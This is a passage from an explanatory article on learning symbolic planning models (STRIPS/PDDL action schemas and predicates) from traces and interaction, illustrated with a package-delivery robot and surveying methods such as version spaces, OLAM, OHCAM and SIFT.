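# Learning symbolic planning models from interaction, and whether they can be checked and trusted

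## What is a symbolic planning model, and what does it mean to learn one?

A symbolic planning model describes how a world works in a language compact enough for a person to read and precise enough for a program to search. It consists of the properties and relations that matter in that world and, for each action, what must be true beforehand and what the action changes. Given the model, a starting situation and a goal, a general-purpose program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. For most of the field's history, people wrote these models by hand. Researchers in action model learning try to derive them from data instead, using logs of past actions, camera images, or an agent's own trial runs in an environment that nobody has described to it.

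### A robot that delivers packages

*Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) previews its algorithms using the example of a robot that delivers packages on a grid of cells. The robot's three actions are move(c,c'), which takes it from cell c to an adjacent cell c'; pick(o,c), which picks up package o from cell c; and drop(o,c), which puts package o down in cell c.

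The model needs predicates to describe what these actions do. Predicates are named properties or relations that are true or false of objects. Here at(c) means that the robot is in cell c, atP(o,c) that package o is in cell c, hold(o) that the robot is holding o, and adjacent(c,c') that two cells touch. A fifth predicate, free, is true when the gripper is empty, which is convenient because the robot can hold at most one package. A state is the set of facts true at one moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false.

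An action schema is a general rule for an action. It has parameters, preconditions (facts that must be true before the action) and effects (facts that the action adds to the state or deletes from it). The delivery domain needs three:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(c,c') | at(c), adjacent(c,c') | at(c') | at(c) |
| pick(o,c) | at(c), atP(o,c), free | hold(o) | atP(o,c), free |
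| drop(o,c) | at(c), hold(o) | atP(o,c), free | hold(o) |

An action a is applicable in a state s if s contains every precondition of a. Applying a removes the facts in del(a) from s and adds the facts in add(a), so the next state is s' = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). All other facts stay the same.

Rules like these, with variables in place of particular objects, are called *lifted*. One pick schema covers every package and every cell. A *propositional* model has no variables, so it needs one rule for picking up package 1 from cell 1, another for picking it up from cell 2, and so on.

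The format of preconditions, added facts and deleted facts goes by the name STRIPS. Planning software normally reads it in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, where pick looks like this:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?o ?c)
  :precondition (and (at ?c) (atP ?o ?c) (free))
  :effect (and (hold ?o) (not (atP ?o ?c)) (not (free))))
```

The predicates and schemas together make up the planning model, also called the domain. A planning problem adds the objects, an initial state and a goal. Suppose there are three cells in a row, c1, c2 and c3. The robot starts in c1 with an empty gripper, a package p lies in c2, and the goal is atP(p,c3). Four actions are enough. (No action changes the adjacency facts, so the table leaves them out.)

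| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | at(c1), atP(p,c2), free |
| 1 | move(c1,c2) | at(c2), atP(p,c2), free |
| 2 | pick(p,c2) | at(c2), hold(p) |
| 3 | move(c2,c3) | at(c3), hold(p) |
| 4 | drop(p,c3) | at(c3), atP(p,c3), free |

Step 3 needs no rule for carrying, because there is no atP fact about package p to update while the robot holds it.

A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is applicable when its turn comes and the last state contains the goal. A planner finds one by search. From c1 the only applicable action is move(c1,c2). From c2 the planner can go back, go on, or pick up the package. This toy problem has only twelve states, so a planner could check them all. Larger problems need more efficient search, but all the information about packages and grids is still in the model, not the planner.

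The format is more than fifty years old. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a still unfinished problem solver for a robot that navigates among objects and rearranges them, and Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, presented it at a conference the next year. An earlier system by Green treated planning as pure theorem proving, so it needed an explicit axiom for every relation that an action leaves unchanged, such as the positions of boxes when the robot moves. STRIPS addressed this difficulty, known as the frame problem, by listing only what each action changes, and its name is still in use. PDDL came in 1998, when the committee of a planning competition wanted different planners to run on the same problems. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, meant it to express the "physics" of a domain without any advice on how to solve problems. Attempts to learn the rules from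 recorded executions are older than PDDL, and Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, cite papers by Wang from 1994 and 1995.

### Why people want such models, and why they would rather not write them

Symbolic models are attractive partly because they are compact. On a ten-by-ten grid with five packages, the delivery domain has about a trillion states, and the same three schemas describe every transition among them. *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) gives a similar logistics example. With m packages and n locations, a propositional model needs m·n separate facts to represent where the packages are, while a lifted model needs one predicate. The difference grows quickly for relations among three or more objects.

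A model also describes how the world works separately from any goal. If the package should go to c1 instead of c3, the schemas stay the same and the planner runs again. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, on valid and invalid action sequences alone, then extracted STRIPS models from the trained networks. Ordinary planners could use those models for exponentially many initial states and goals that had not come up in training. The models were propositional, so they were tied to a fixed set of objects. Handling more objects requires a lifted model. As Juba and colleagues point out, a propositional model of a world with 8 blocks is no use for a problem with 9.

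People can also read a schema. Someone who knows the robot can notice a missing condition in the pick rule and fix one line. This advantage is easy to overrate, because unaided readers evidently miss some mistakes. In *MyPDDL* (Strobel and Kirsch, 2020), people with syntax highlighting found 36% more errors in a faulty domain file than people without it.

Hand-written models do have mistakes. The opening example in the 1998 PDDL manual, a three-action domain about a briefcase, declares the predicate *in* with two arguments and then uses it with one. A syntax checker catches errors like that. Errors of meaning are worse because the file still runs. Suppose the delivery domain omits the fact that move deletes at(c). After one step, the robot is in both c1 and c2 according to the model. Asked to bring the package from c2 to c1, a planner will return move(c1,c2), pick(p,c2), drop(p,c1). This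 plan is valid in the model, but it leaves a real robot in c2 with the package in its gripper. If the domain instead omits the fact that drop adds free, the robot can deliver one package but never pick up another, so the planner reports that a two-package problem has no solution.

Bercher and colleagues describe both kinds of failure, plans that do not work and valid plans that the model rules out, and they call writing models tedious and error-prone even for planning experts. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) lists writing models among the main bottlenecks to using this kind of reasoning. Neither work measures how many hours it takes to write a model, but papers throughout the literature on learning models make the same complaint, even those that disagree on most other points.

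Instead of a symbolic model, a machine can learn a policy from experience, which maps the task and what the agent has seen so far to the next action, without a planner. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that one policy can serve several tasks if it takes the task as an input, but that learning good behaviour from scratch by trial and error may require too many resources to be practical. Alternatively, a neural network can learn to predict what happens next, either as future observations such as video frames or in a compressed internal code. Such neural world models share the division of labour described above, since one model can serve many goals, and they do not depend on anyone finding the right predicates. However, Gösgens and colleagues judge that they lack lifting and legibility, describing the learned dynamics as "opaque and propositional". Núñez-Molina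 and colleagues observed a related difference between neural and symbolic models. Transformers with the usual form of attention failed on action sequences much longer than those in training, whereas a STRIPS model extracted from a transformer trained only on short sequences still worked.

### What a learner may be given

Planning models are usually learned from a set of traces. A trace is a recorded sequence of actions, with or without observations of the states in between. Researchers generally assume that some true model, which they call the hidden model, produced the traces. The more information the traces contain about the hidden model, the easier it is to recover.

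| The learner receives | What that looks like in the delivery domain | What the learner must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Full symbolic states and actions | {at(c2), atP(p,c2), free}, pick(p,c2), {at(c2), hold(p)} | Preconditions and effects |
| Partial or noisy states | The same record with some facts missing or wrong | The true facts as well |
| Actions only | move(c1,c2), pick(p,c2), move(c2,c3), drop(p,c3) | The predicates as well |
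| Images, usually with the actions | Photographs of the grid before and after pick(p,c2) | A way to tell from a picture whether hold(p) is true |
| Raw interaction | Pixels on a screen and a few unexplained buttons | Objects, predicates, rules, and what counts as success |

When the traces record full states, a learner can work out much of the model by comparing the states before and after each action. In the first row of the table, hold(p) appears during the action, so pick must add it; atP(p,c2) and free disappear, so pick must delete them. Preconditions are less obvious, because everything that was true before the action is a candidate, and a candidate is ruled out only when a trace shows the action succeeding without it.

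The subtraction is unreliable under partial observation, because a fact the learner did not see may still have been true. A robot might see only the packages in its own cell, for example, which Gösgens and colleagues call local observability. If noise makes a sensor miss the package even once when the robot picks it up, a learner that treats its data as correct will remove atP(o,c) from the preconditions of pick, and no later trace will restore it.

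When traces contain only actions, a learner has no state facts to compare, but it can still use the order of the actions as evidence. No valid trace contains move(c1,c2) twice in a row, so the first move must use up something the second one needs, and the learner can postulate a predicate to represent it. The SIFT algorithm, from *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024), learns predicates in this way along with the rules. These predicates have no meaningful names. The predicate a person would call at(c) may be named f1(c), and someone has to work out what it stands for.

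Even a bare action sequence can contain a lot of information. The entry pick(p,c2) records which cell the package came from. An ordinary log would leave out the cell because the robot can only pick up from the cell it is in. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) introduced an extension called STRIPS+ to handle such omitted arguments, which are determined by the preconditions.

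A system that learns from images must also link raw observations to predicates, which is called grounding. (Planning researchers also use the word for replacing the variables in a schema with objects.) The grounding is usually a classifier or a small program that decides whether a predicate holds in a picture. Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026) learn the grounding and the action rules together in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*. The two are hard to separate. In their example, the gripper is outside the camera's view after the robot picks up block A, so the picture doesn't show whether holding(A) is true. The system may be able to work this out from earlier and later pictures and the known actions, but only by using the action rules it is still learning.

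Their setting also shows that the table is not a strict ranking. The learner sees images instead of states, but it is given the list of predicates, the full arguments of every action and a complete symbolic description of the final state. SIFT is given none of the predicates but does not have to interpret images. Results from the two settings are therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

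In the last row, almost everything is missing. Reinforcement learning environments often have actions without arguments, such as right(), up(), pick() and drop(), and in a video game they may not even have names. The learner has to decide which patches of the screen are objects before it can work out what is true of them. It also has to choose which actions to try, because it isn't given a record of earlier ones, and infer from the outcomes what counts as winning. After a bad experiment in a video game, the learner can restart, but Zhu notes that in real environments interaction may be expensive and a reset may not be possible.

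### Consistent, sound and complete

The robot that "delivered" its package to c1 without leaving c2 had a plan that was correct in the model. This kind of correctness is the easiest to guarantee, because a planner checks every step against the schemas. Whether the model fits the recorded data and whether it fits the world are two separate questions, and the literature has fairly exact terms for both kinds of fit.

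A model is *consistent* if it contradicts none of the recorded traces. For every recorded step from s through a to s', the preconditions of a must be true in s, its effects must be true in s', and nothing else may have changed. This is a weak requirement. A pick schema with the right effects but no preconditions agrees with every successful pick on record, yet a planner using it will have the robot in c1 reach for the package in c2. If the traces included a failed attempt of that kind, the schema would be inconsistent. Aineto and Scala allow for such negative examples, but many data sets contain only successes.

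A model is *sound*, or *safe* as many authors call it, if every plan it allows also works in the real environment, with the predicted result. In the notation of Aineto and Scala, T(M) is the set of all transitions ⟨s, a, s'⟩ that a model M allows, and M is sound with respect to the true model M* when T(M) ⊆ T(M*). *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) requires a plan to pass through the same states in reality as in the model, so reaching the goal by luck is not enough.

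Suppose that in all the traces the robot moved only with an empty gripper, and put each package down in the cell where it had picked it up. A cautious learner keeps every condition it cannot rule out, so its move schema requires the gripper to be free. The resulting model is sound but useless for deliveries, because it never allows the robot to move while holding a package. One recorded move with a package in the gripper would remove this condition. Aineto and Scala observe that, in the extreme, a model whose preconditions no state can satisfy is trivially sound, since it allows no actions.

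A model is *complete* if it allows every plan that the real environment allows, that is, if T(M) ⊇ T(M*). If only free is removed from the preconditions of pick, the delivery domain is complete but no longer sound. It allows every real delivery plan, but also impossible ones in which the robot picks up a second package while holding the first. Plans from such a model may fail, but the model can still be used to show that a task is impossible. If an exhaustive search of the model finds no plan that delivers the package, then no such plan exists in the real environment either.

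Both definitions assume that a true model of the right kind exists. Juba and colleagues assume that each action has a fixed outcome and that the learner sees every fact, which they consider reasonable for video games and for warehouses designed around robots. A gripper that lets one package in fifty slip violates the fixed-outcome assumption. The data then contain two different results for the same action in the same state, and no STRIPS model is consistent with both. Aineto and Scala's algorithm can detect this because its set of candidate models becomes empty, but we cannot tell from an empty set whether the data were noisy or no STRIPS model could describe the environment.

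The comparison also needs a shared vocabulary. If a learner has invented its own predicates, nobody can match its states fact by fact with the true ones. Gösgens and colleagues (2026) compare behaviour instead, and call two domains equivalent when they accept and reject the same action sequences.

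## How are action rules learned when the symbols are given?

Action rules are easiest to learn when someone has already chosen the predicates and the traces record which facts held before and after every action. The learner then only has to find out what each action requires and what it changes. It can start with every possible rule and discard those that an observation contradicts.

### Narrowing down pick(o,c)

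In the delivery domain, the schema for pick(o,c) is lifted, so its preconditions can mention only the package o, the cell c, or no object at all. The candidates are at(c), atP(o,c), hold(o) and free. If the log also records lit(c), which is true when the light is on in cell c, there are five candidates. The light doesn't affect the gripper, but the learner isn't given that information. If preconditions can only require facts to be true, any subset of these five facts could be the correct set of preconditions, so there are 2⁵ = 32 hypotheses.

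When the action succeeds, any fact that was false at that moment cannot be a precondition. When the action fails, at least one of the false facts must be a precondition. In the table, c2 is lit and c3 is dark.

| Observation | Most cautious hypothesis | Most permissive hypotheses | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | at(c), atP(o,c), hold(o), free, lit(c) | no conditions | 32 |
| 1. In c2 with an empty gripper, the robot picks up p | at(c), atP(o,c), free, lit(c) | no conditions | 16 |
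| 2. From c1, holding q, it reaches for p in c2 and fails | at(c), atP(o,c), free, lit(c) | at(c) alone, or free alone | 12 |
| 3. In c3 with an empty gripper, it picks up r | at(c), atP(o,c), free | at(c) alone, or free alone | 6 |
| 4. In c2, holding q, it reaches for p in c2 and fails | at(c), atP(o,c), free | free alone | 4 |

Observation 2 is ambiguous because the robot was in the wrong cell and its gripper was full. In observation 4 only the gripper was wrong, so free must be a precondition. But the full gripper is then enough to explain observation 2, which leaves the learner with no evidence that the robot must be in the package's cell. Only one hypothesis would remain after two more failures, one with an empty gripper in the wrong cell and one in which the robot reaches for a package that is somewhere else.

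Aineto and Scala call the set of all hypotheses that fit the data a *version space*, a term they take from Mitchell (1982). A learner stores only the two boundaries of this set and never needs to list its members, because every hypothesis between the boundaries fits the data. The cautious boundary is always a single set of conditions, the intersection of all the states in which the action succeeded. The permissive boundary can contain several alternative sets of conditions, as it did after observation 2.

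Effects have boundaries too. An action certainly has every effect that the learner has seen happen, and it cannot have an effect that was absent from any state that followed it. Observation 1 shows the three real effects of pick, but picking might also switch on the light, since the light was on before and after. Observation 3 rules this out, because c3 stayed dark. No observation will show whether pick "adds" at(c), because the robot is always in the cell already. This does no harm, since Aineto and Scala prove that all the surviving versions of the effects predict the same next state wherever the cautious preconditions hold.

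The ambiguity can matter outside the cautious preconditions. Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, report a case from a Minecraft crafting task. Their learner had only crafted sticks when it had none, so it inferred that crafting sets the number of sticks to four, but it adds four. The cautious model also required the number to be zero beforehand, so its predictions stayed correct. The permissive model dropped that condition and got the totals wrong.

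The cautious boundary gives a sound model, and the permissive boundary gives a complete one. Ordinary STRIPS cannot express the complete model, because its preconditions may contain an "or" and it has to allow several outcomes where the surviving hypotheses disagree about the effects. Only the complete model gains from failures. Aineto and Scala tested both models on four standard planning domains. They added superfluous parameters to the actions because the original versions yielded almost nothing new after the second problem. The complete model usually predicted better early on and the sound model later, and neither was better overall.

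### How older systems handled missing and noisy states

This form of elimination needs a full and correct record, but much of the earlier work started from worse data. Yang, Wu and Jiang (2007), in *Learning action models from plan examples using weighted MAX-SAT*, described ARMS, a system that learns from example plans with few or no intermediate states. Having people label every state would cost too much, according to *ARMS*, a shorter paper on the system. ARMS instead looks for actions that often occur together. If pick(o,c) regularly comes before a drop of the same package, then pick probably adds something that drop needs. Each such guess becomes a weighted logical constraint, and a solver looks for the model that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight, which is the weighted MAX-SAT problem. Because the model doesn't have to satisfy every constraint, it may contradict some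 of the example plans.

FAMA, published in 2019, requires the learned model to be consistent with the records and uses a planner to find one. The method, which goes back to *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (2019), turns learning into a planning problem. Some steps of the plan add a precondition or effect to an initially unfinished model, others replay the recorded actions with that model, and the goal is to get through all the records. The planner also fills in unobserved states, so FAMA can work from as little as an initial and a final state. With so little data, many models fit, and FAMA returns one of them. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* points out that neither ARMS nor FAMA guarantees that the learned actions will be applicable in reality.

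*Action Model Learning from Noisy Traces* (Lamanna and Serafini, 2024) introduced NOLAM, which handles noise by computing the probability that each fact is a precondition or an effect, given the traces. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor misses a package 5% of the time and the log shows atP(o,c) in 19 of 20 successful picks. If atP(o,c) is a precondition, the probability of that record is 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.019. If it is irrelevant and appears half the time, the probability is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The record is therefore roughly 20,000 times more likely if atP(o,c) is a precondition, yet strict elimination would reject it because of the one miss.

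### Choosing which actions to try

All these systems learn from whatever traces they are given. In the table above, a learner that could choose its own experiments would have skipped the ambiguous observation 2. *Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning* (Lamanna, Saetti and colleagues, 2021) presents OLAM, which does choose its own experiments. OLAM starts by assuming that each action has every possible precondition and no effects. In each round, it looks for a reachable state in which it could still learn something from trying an action, either because the state lacks a combination of the action's candidate preconditions that OLAM has not yet tested or because one of the action's possible effects is still undecided. A planner finds a way to reach that state, and OLAM tries the action there. If the action succeeds, OLAM removes the missing preconditions from its candidates; if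 it fails, OLAM records that at least one of them is necessary. Every round shrinks or extends one of finitely many finite sets, so the procedure must stop. From the state in which it stops, the plans that its model allows are exactly the plans that work.

Lamanna and colleagues ran OLAM in simulators of 23 benchmark domains. In 14 of them, OLAM learned the model from a single small problem. The learned models never lacked a precondition, and they lacked effects only in the Rover domain. Some actions there add and delete the same fact, which OLAM assumes cannot happen. Most models kept a few superfluous preconditions, which no experiment could test because they were true in every state the agent could reach. OLAM averaged above 0.9 on each of two accuracy scores that run from 0 to 1, while a version that explored at random averaged 0.45 and 0.63.

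OLAM also matched or beat FAMA on all 13 domains where the team compared them, usually with fewer actions, and took 5 seconds instead of 510 on the blocks domain. These results are better evidence for the value of well-chosen data than for the superiority of OLAM's algorithm. FAMA learned from traces that nobody had designed to be informative. The comparison also used full observations, which OLAM needs, so FAMA's main strength, learning from partial observations, did not help it.

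OLAM plans with cautious preconditions. *Optimistic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Using Symbolic Model Estimates* (Sreedharan and Katz, NeurIPS 2023) instead starts with the most permissive model, in which every action is always possible and makes every fact true. If the goal is atP(p,c3), this model predicts that the robot can reach it in one step with drop(p,c3). When the robot tries the action and it fails, the model is updated to require at least one of the facts that were false at the time, and the planner proposes something else. When an action succeeds, the effects that did not occur are removed from the model.

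Sreedharan and Katz prove that this procedure ends after finitely many steps and finds a path to the goal if one exists, provided the planner always finds a plan when the model has one. The proof relies on the fact that no update ever rules out a sequence of actions that really reaches the goal. The theorem assumes a finite world with fixed outcomes, in which the agent can return to the start after each attempt and mistakes carry no penalty.

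It also puts no useful limit on the number of attempts. The lifted version reached the goal within ten minutes in all 15 test problems, five each from a blocks domain, an elevator domain and a gripper domain. Without lifting, so that nothing learned about one block carried over to another, it solved seven, and a standard reinforcement learning method (Q-learning) solved four. But one gripper problem took the lifted version more than 600,000 steps on average, which is practical in a simulator but not on a robot.

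An agent can also keep both boundaries. NOAM, the learner in the Minecraft example, does this and handles numbers as well as true-or-false facts. It looks for a plan with its cautious model first, then with its permissive one. If both fail, it explores, preferring actions whose applicability is still uncertain. Mordoch and colleagues tested the two models separately after 80 training problems. On Driverlog, a transport domain, the cautious model solved 53% of the test problems and the permissive one solved all of them. On the task of crafting a pogo stick, the cautious model solved 81% and the permissive one 24%, because 76% of the permissive model's plans contained an action that could not be carried out. The cautious model never produced such a plan in any domain. Nearly all its failures came from running out of time or finding no plan. The rest were in a domain called Farmland, where numerical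 imprecision made its plans for 4% of the problems miss the goal.

### Effects that depend on the circumstances

In STRIPS, an action always has the same effects, and it affects only the objects it names. Many real actions don't work this way. When a robot wipes a plate with a sponge, water stays on the plate only if the sponge is wet. This is a *conditional* effect, one that occurs only if some further condition holds. Wiping also knocks off any can standing on the plate. Since wipe(sponge, plate) does not name the can, the rule needs a *quantified* effect, one that applies to every object of a certain description.

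Such rules enlarge the search enormously, since any combination of facts might be the condition for any effect. In August 2026, Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, presented OHCAM, which avoids listing the combinations. For each possible effect it starts with three hypotheses: the action never changes the fact, always adds it, or always deletes it. It scores a hypothesis h as

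L(h) = |C| log α + (number of wrong predictions) log ε,

where |C| is the number of conditions in h, and α and ε are numbers between 0 and 1. Both logarithms are negative, so conditions and errors both lower the score. A wrong prediction counts against a hypothesis without eliminating it, which makes the method tolerant of noise.

On the robot, α and ε were both 0.1, so with logarithms to base 10 each condition and each error lowers the score by one point. Suppose the robot wipes a dry plate ten times, four of them with a wet sponge, and water appears only those four times. The rule "wiping never leaves water" makes four errors and scores −4, and "wiping always leaves water" makes six and scores −6. Adding a condition to the second rule might remove all six errors for the loss of one point, so OHCAM tries it, and "wiping leaves water if the sponge is wet" scores −1. OHCAM adds conditions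 only when they could raise the score, and a second condition would bring it to −2 at best, so the search stops. For quantified effects, OHCAM looks for a chain of relations from the affected object to one that the action names, such as a can that is on the plate.

OHCAM chooses its experiments by simulating short sequences of actions and favoring those for which its leading hypotheses' predictions differ most. Jewett and colleagues allowed it 100 actions per domain, then tested it on ten harder problems. The table shows the percentage solved. Conditional-SAM, a cautious learner from *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, learned from expert demonstrations instead.

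| Domain | Typical complication | OHCAM | Conditional-SAM | OLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | none that matters | 96 | 100 | 20 |
| Maintenance | one visit repairs every plane at the airport | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| Briefcase | the contents move with the case | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Miconic | lift passengers get out only at their own floor | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| CityCar | demolishing a road affects a car on it | 70 | 10 | 0 |
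| Nurikabe | a tile puzzle with up to three conditions per effect | 96 | 0 | 0 |

OLAM's zeros are expected because its models cannot express these effects. Conditional-SAM scored zero on Nurikabe even though its model predicted every test transition correctly, because its learned preconditions were so complicated that the planner often ran out of time. CityCar was hard for all the algorithms because the learner has to demolish a road while a car is on it to discover what happens.

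Jewett and colleagues also tried OHCAM on a robot arm, where about 5% of actions failed because of perception errors. After 250 actions, its models solved all ten tasks with magnetic blocks and all five cleaning tasks. Models without conditional effects solved 20% of the block tasks and 40% of the cleaning tasks. The team repeated any run that failed because of perception or execution noise, so these figures measure the learned rules, not the robot's reliability. A person supervised every robot experiment because a wrong move with the magnets could overload the arm's joints. Sreedharan and Katz assume that mistakes do no harm, which is true in a simulator but not on this robot.

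### Where the predicates come from

In every experiment so far, people supplied the vocabulary. Jewett and colleagues wrote the programs that detect from camera data whether one object is on another. Sreedharan and Katz ask a person to name the predicates and provide examples to train a classifier for each one. According to *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, the observations in almost all work on learning lifted models reveal the predicates and how many arguments each one takes.

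Even the cautious learner is unreliable when the vocabulary lacks a symbol it needs. Suppose the delivery log had no column for free. Observations 1 and 4 would then look identical, with the robot and package p both in c2, yet one attempt succeeded and the other failed. No hypothesis would fit both, so the version space would be empty. If the log contained only successes, this contradiction would not appear. The learner would choose at(c), atP(o,c) as its most cautious rule, and a planner using the resulting model would send a robot with a full gripper to pick up a second package.

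## Can the symbols be recovered from action sequences?

The cautious learner whose log had no column for the predicate "free" could not have added one, because it chose its preconditions from a fixed list of predicates. The SIFT algorithm of Gösgens and colleagues starts without such a list and learns only from successful action sequences. Given suitable sequences, it learns a lifted model that accepts exactly the same plans as the hidden model.

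### How SIFT tests a predicate

SIFT describes a predicate by the actions that change it. Only move changes where the robot is, and move(c,c') changes it for two cells, the one in its first argument and the one in its second. SIFT writes these two connections as move[1] and move[2] and calls them *action patterns*. A *feature* is a pair ⟨k, B⟩, where k is the number of arguments the predicate takes and B is the set of all action patterns that affect it. The feature for at(c) is therefore

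⟨1, {move[1], move[2]}⟩.

The feature for atP(o,c) is ⟨2, {pick[1,2], drop[1,2]}⟩, since the package is the first argument of both actions and the cell is the second. The predicate free has no arguments, so its feature is ⟨0, {pick[], drop[]}⟩.

A feature does not specify which patterns make the predicate true and which make it false. SIFT has to find signs for them that agree with the traces, and it rejects the feature if there are none. The test rests on a simple observation: after an action has made a fact true, the next action that changes this fact must make it false, and the other way round. Suppose the robot on the row of three cells leaves this log:

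move(c1,c2), pick(p,c2), move(c2,c3), drop(p,c3), pick(p,c3), move(c3,c2)

To test the feature for at(c), SIFT goes through the cells one at a time. Three actions would affect at(c2): the robot enters c2 (move[2]), leaves it (move[1]) and enters it again (move[2]). Consecutive actions in this list must have opposite signs, so move[1] and move[2] must differ. Cell c3 adds the same constraint and c1 adds none. The feature survives because the constraint can be satisfied by letting move[2] add the fact and move[1] delete it. The reverse assignment also works and gives a predicate that means "the robot is not in c". The plans are the same either way, because SIFT allows negative preconditions.

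The candidate ⟨1, {pick[1]}⟩ is a supposed property of packages that only picking changes. The robot picks up p twice with no other action from the set in between, so the sign of pick[1] would have to be the opposite of itself. SIFT therefore rejects the candidate. The last row of the table shows a less obvious failure.

| Candidate | Relevant patterns, in order | Constraints on the signs | Result |
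|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨1, {move[1], move[2]}⟩ | for c2: move[2], move[1], move[2] | move[1] ≠ move[2] | survives, as at(c) |
| ⟨1, {pick[1], drop[1]}⟩ | for p: pick[1], drop[1], pick[1] | pick[1] ≠ drop[1] | survives, as hold(o) |
| ⟨1, {pick[1]}⟩ | for p: pick[1], pick[1] | pick[1] ≠ pick[1] | rejected |
| ⟨1, {move[1], move[2], pick[2]}⟩ | for c2: move[2], pick[2], move[1], move[2] | all three differ from one another | rejected, as there are only two signs |

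Such constraints are a special case of 2-CNF satisfiability, the easy problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve at most two yes-or-no variables. SIFT gives one pattern an arbitrary sign, gives the opposite sign to every pattern that must differ from it, and continues until it finds a contradiction or runs out of patterns. The time for a test grows linearly with the length of the traces.

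The number of candidates is a bigger difficulty. The Gripper domain, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, has only three actions, but they yield 14 patterns with two arguments. That makes 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 possible two-argument features. SIFT reduces this number by inferring types. If the same object appears in two argument positions, both positions must have the same type, and a feature about balls need not include patterns about rooms. Using these types and fixing the order of arguments reduces the candidates to 12.

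The surviving features determine the effects of every action and let SIFT reconstruct the states. If move(c1,c2) makes at(c2) true, then at(c2) was false before and stays true until the robot leaves. SIFT then uses these values to find preconditions, much as the cautious learner in the previous section does. The robot was in the package's cell both times it picked up p, so at(c) becomes a precondition of pick, although pick does not change it.

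Relations that no action changes, such as adjacent(c,c'), can't be recovered this way. Instead, SIFT just records which combinations of objects occurred in each action. This record can't be reused on a new grid, but neither can a hand-written list of adjacent cells, because every planning problem has to supply its own.

### What the guarantee covers

SIFT assumes that the hidden model is *well-formed*, meaning that no action adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false. Without this assumption, the signs need not alternate. If the robot could press a "light on" button in a lit cell, the log might contain two presses in a row, and SIFT would reject the true predicate lit(c). Some standard benchmarks violate the assumption. In the Satellite domain, a satellite can photograph a target it has already photographed. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for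 Classical Planning* (Reiter, Gebler and Geffner, 2026) reports that 78% of the image-taking actions in its random runs changed nothing.

For well-formed domains, Gösgens and colleagues prove that the features of the true predicates pass the test on any set of traces. More data can therefore remove only false candidates, and since there are finitely many candidates, some finite set of traces removes all the false ones. The learned domain is then equivalent to the hidden one. In this theorem, the traces may be *extended traces*, which also record which of them pass through the same state.

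The theorem gives no way to recognise a sufficient set of traces, and Gösgens and colleagues suspect that the question may be undecidable in general. They instead ran experiments on 14 standard domains. For each domain, they generated five random action sequences, learned a model from them, and checked on larger problems whether it accepted valid sequences and rejected invalid ones. They set the sequence length to roughly the minimum at which the models passed every check, so the 100% scores on 12 of the domains are best read as a measure of how much data SIFT needs. The Tower of Hanoi needed sequences of 25 actions, a version of the delivery domain needed 350, and a variant of the Grid domain needed 800. With one delivery sequence instead of five, only 36% of the checks succeeded, and with two, 68% did.

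A run on these 12 domains took between 17 seconds and 22 minutes, including the time to generate the data and check the result. SIFT also processed the complete state graph of the 8-puzzle, with 181,440 states and almost half a million transitions, in a little over three hours.

The two failures were Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and the original version of Grid, where a robot opens locked cells with keys. Even with sequences of 10,000 actions, only 4% of the checks succeeded in Sokoban and none in Grid. In Sokoban, random pushes soon leave the boxes stuck, so the rest of the sequence contains nothing new. When the team added an action for pulling boxes, sequences of 300 actions were enough. In Grid, the robot unlocks each cell only once, from one side, so no ordinary sequence can show that unlocking it from another side would have led to the same state. SIFT learned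 both domains from extended traces.

In most domains SIFT also found more predicates than the hidden model contains, such as 26 instead of 2 in the 8-puzzle. The extra ones are correct but redundant. In the blocks domain, for example, one is true when either of two blocks is directly on top of the other, but it doesn't distinguish which block is on top. The extra predicates don't harm planning, but they make the model harder to read. Noise is a more serious problem, because one wrongly recorded action can eliminate a true predicate. Gösgens and colleagues suggest rejecting a feature only after several traces have contradicted it, but they have not tested this.

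### Two earlier approaches

SIFT's central idea comes from LOCM (Cresswell, McCluskey and West, 2013). Like SIFT, LOCM learns from action sequences and looks at pairs of actions that share an object when no action between them involves that object. LOCM is fast, but it is a heuristic, and it is unclear which domains it works for. Gösgens and colleagues give a four-action example in which it fails. In everyday terms, a worker fetches a part, puts it into either the left or the right slot of a box, and ships the box when both slots are full. Because one predicate is enough to explain why the worker cannot ship twice in a row, LOCM finds a predicate for only one slot, and a planner using its model would ship half-empty boxes.

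Bonet and Geffner's 2020 approach needs even less information about the actions. It starts from a complete map of a small problem, in which every state is an anonymous point and every arrow is labeled only with the name of an action, without arguments. A solver for weighted MAX-SAT, the constraint problem that ARMS also uses, then looks for the simplest planning problem that would produce this map. Like SIFT, the method is sound and complete, but Gösgens and colleagues say it is limited to maps with a few hundred states.

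### Do the arguments give the model away?

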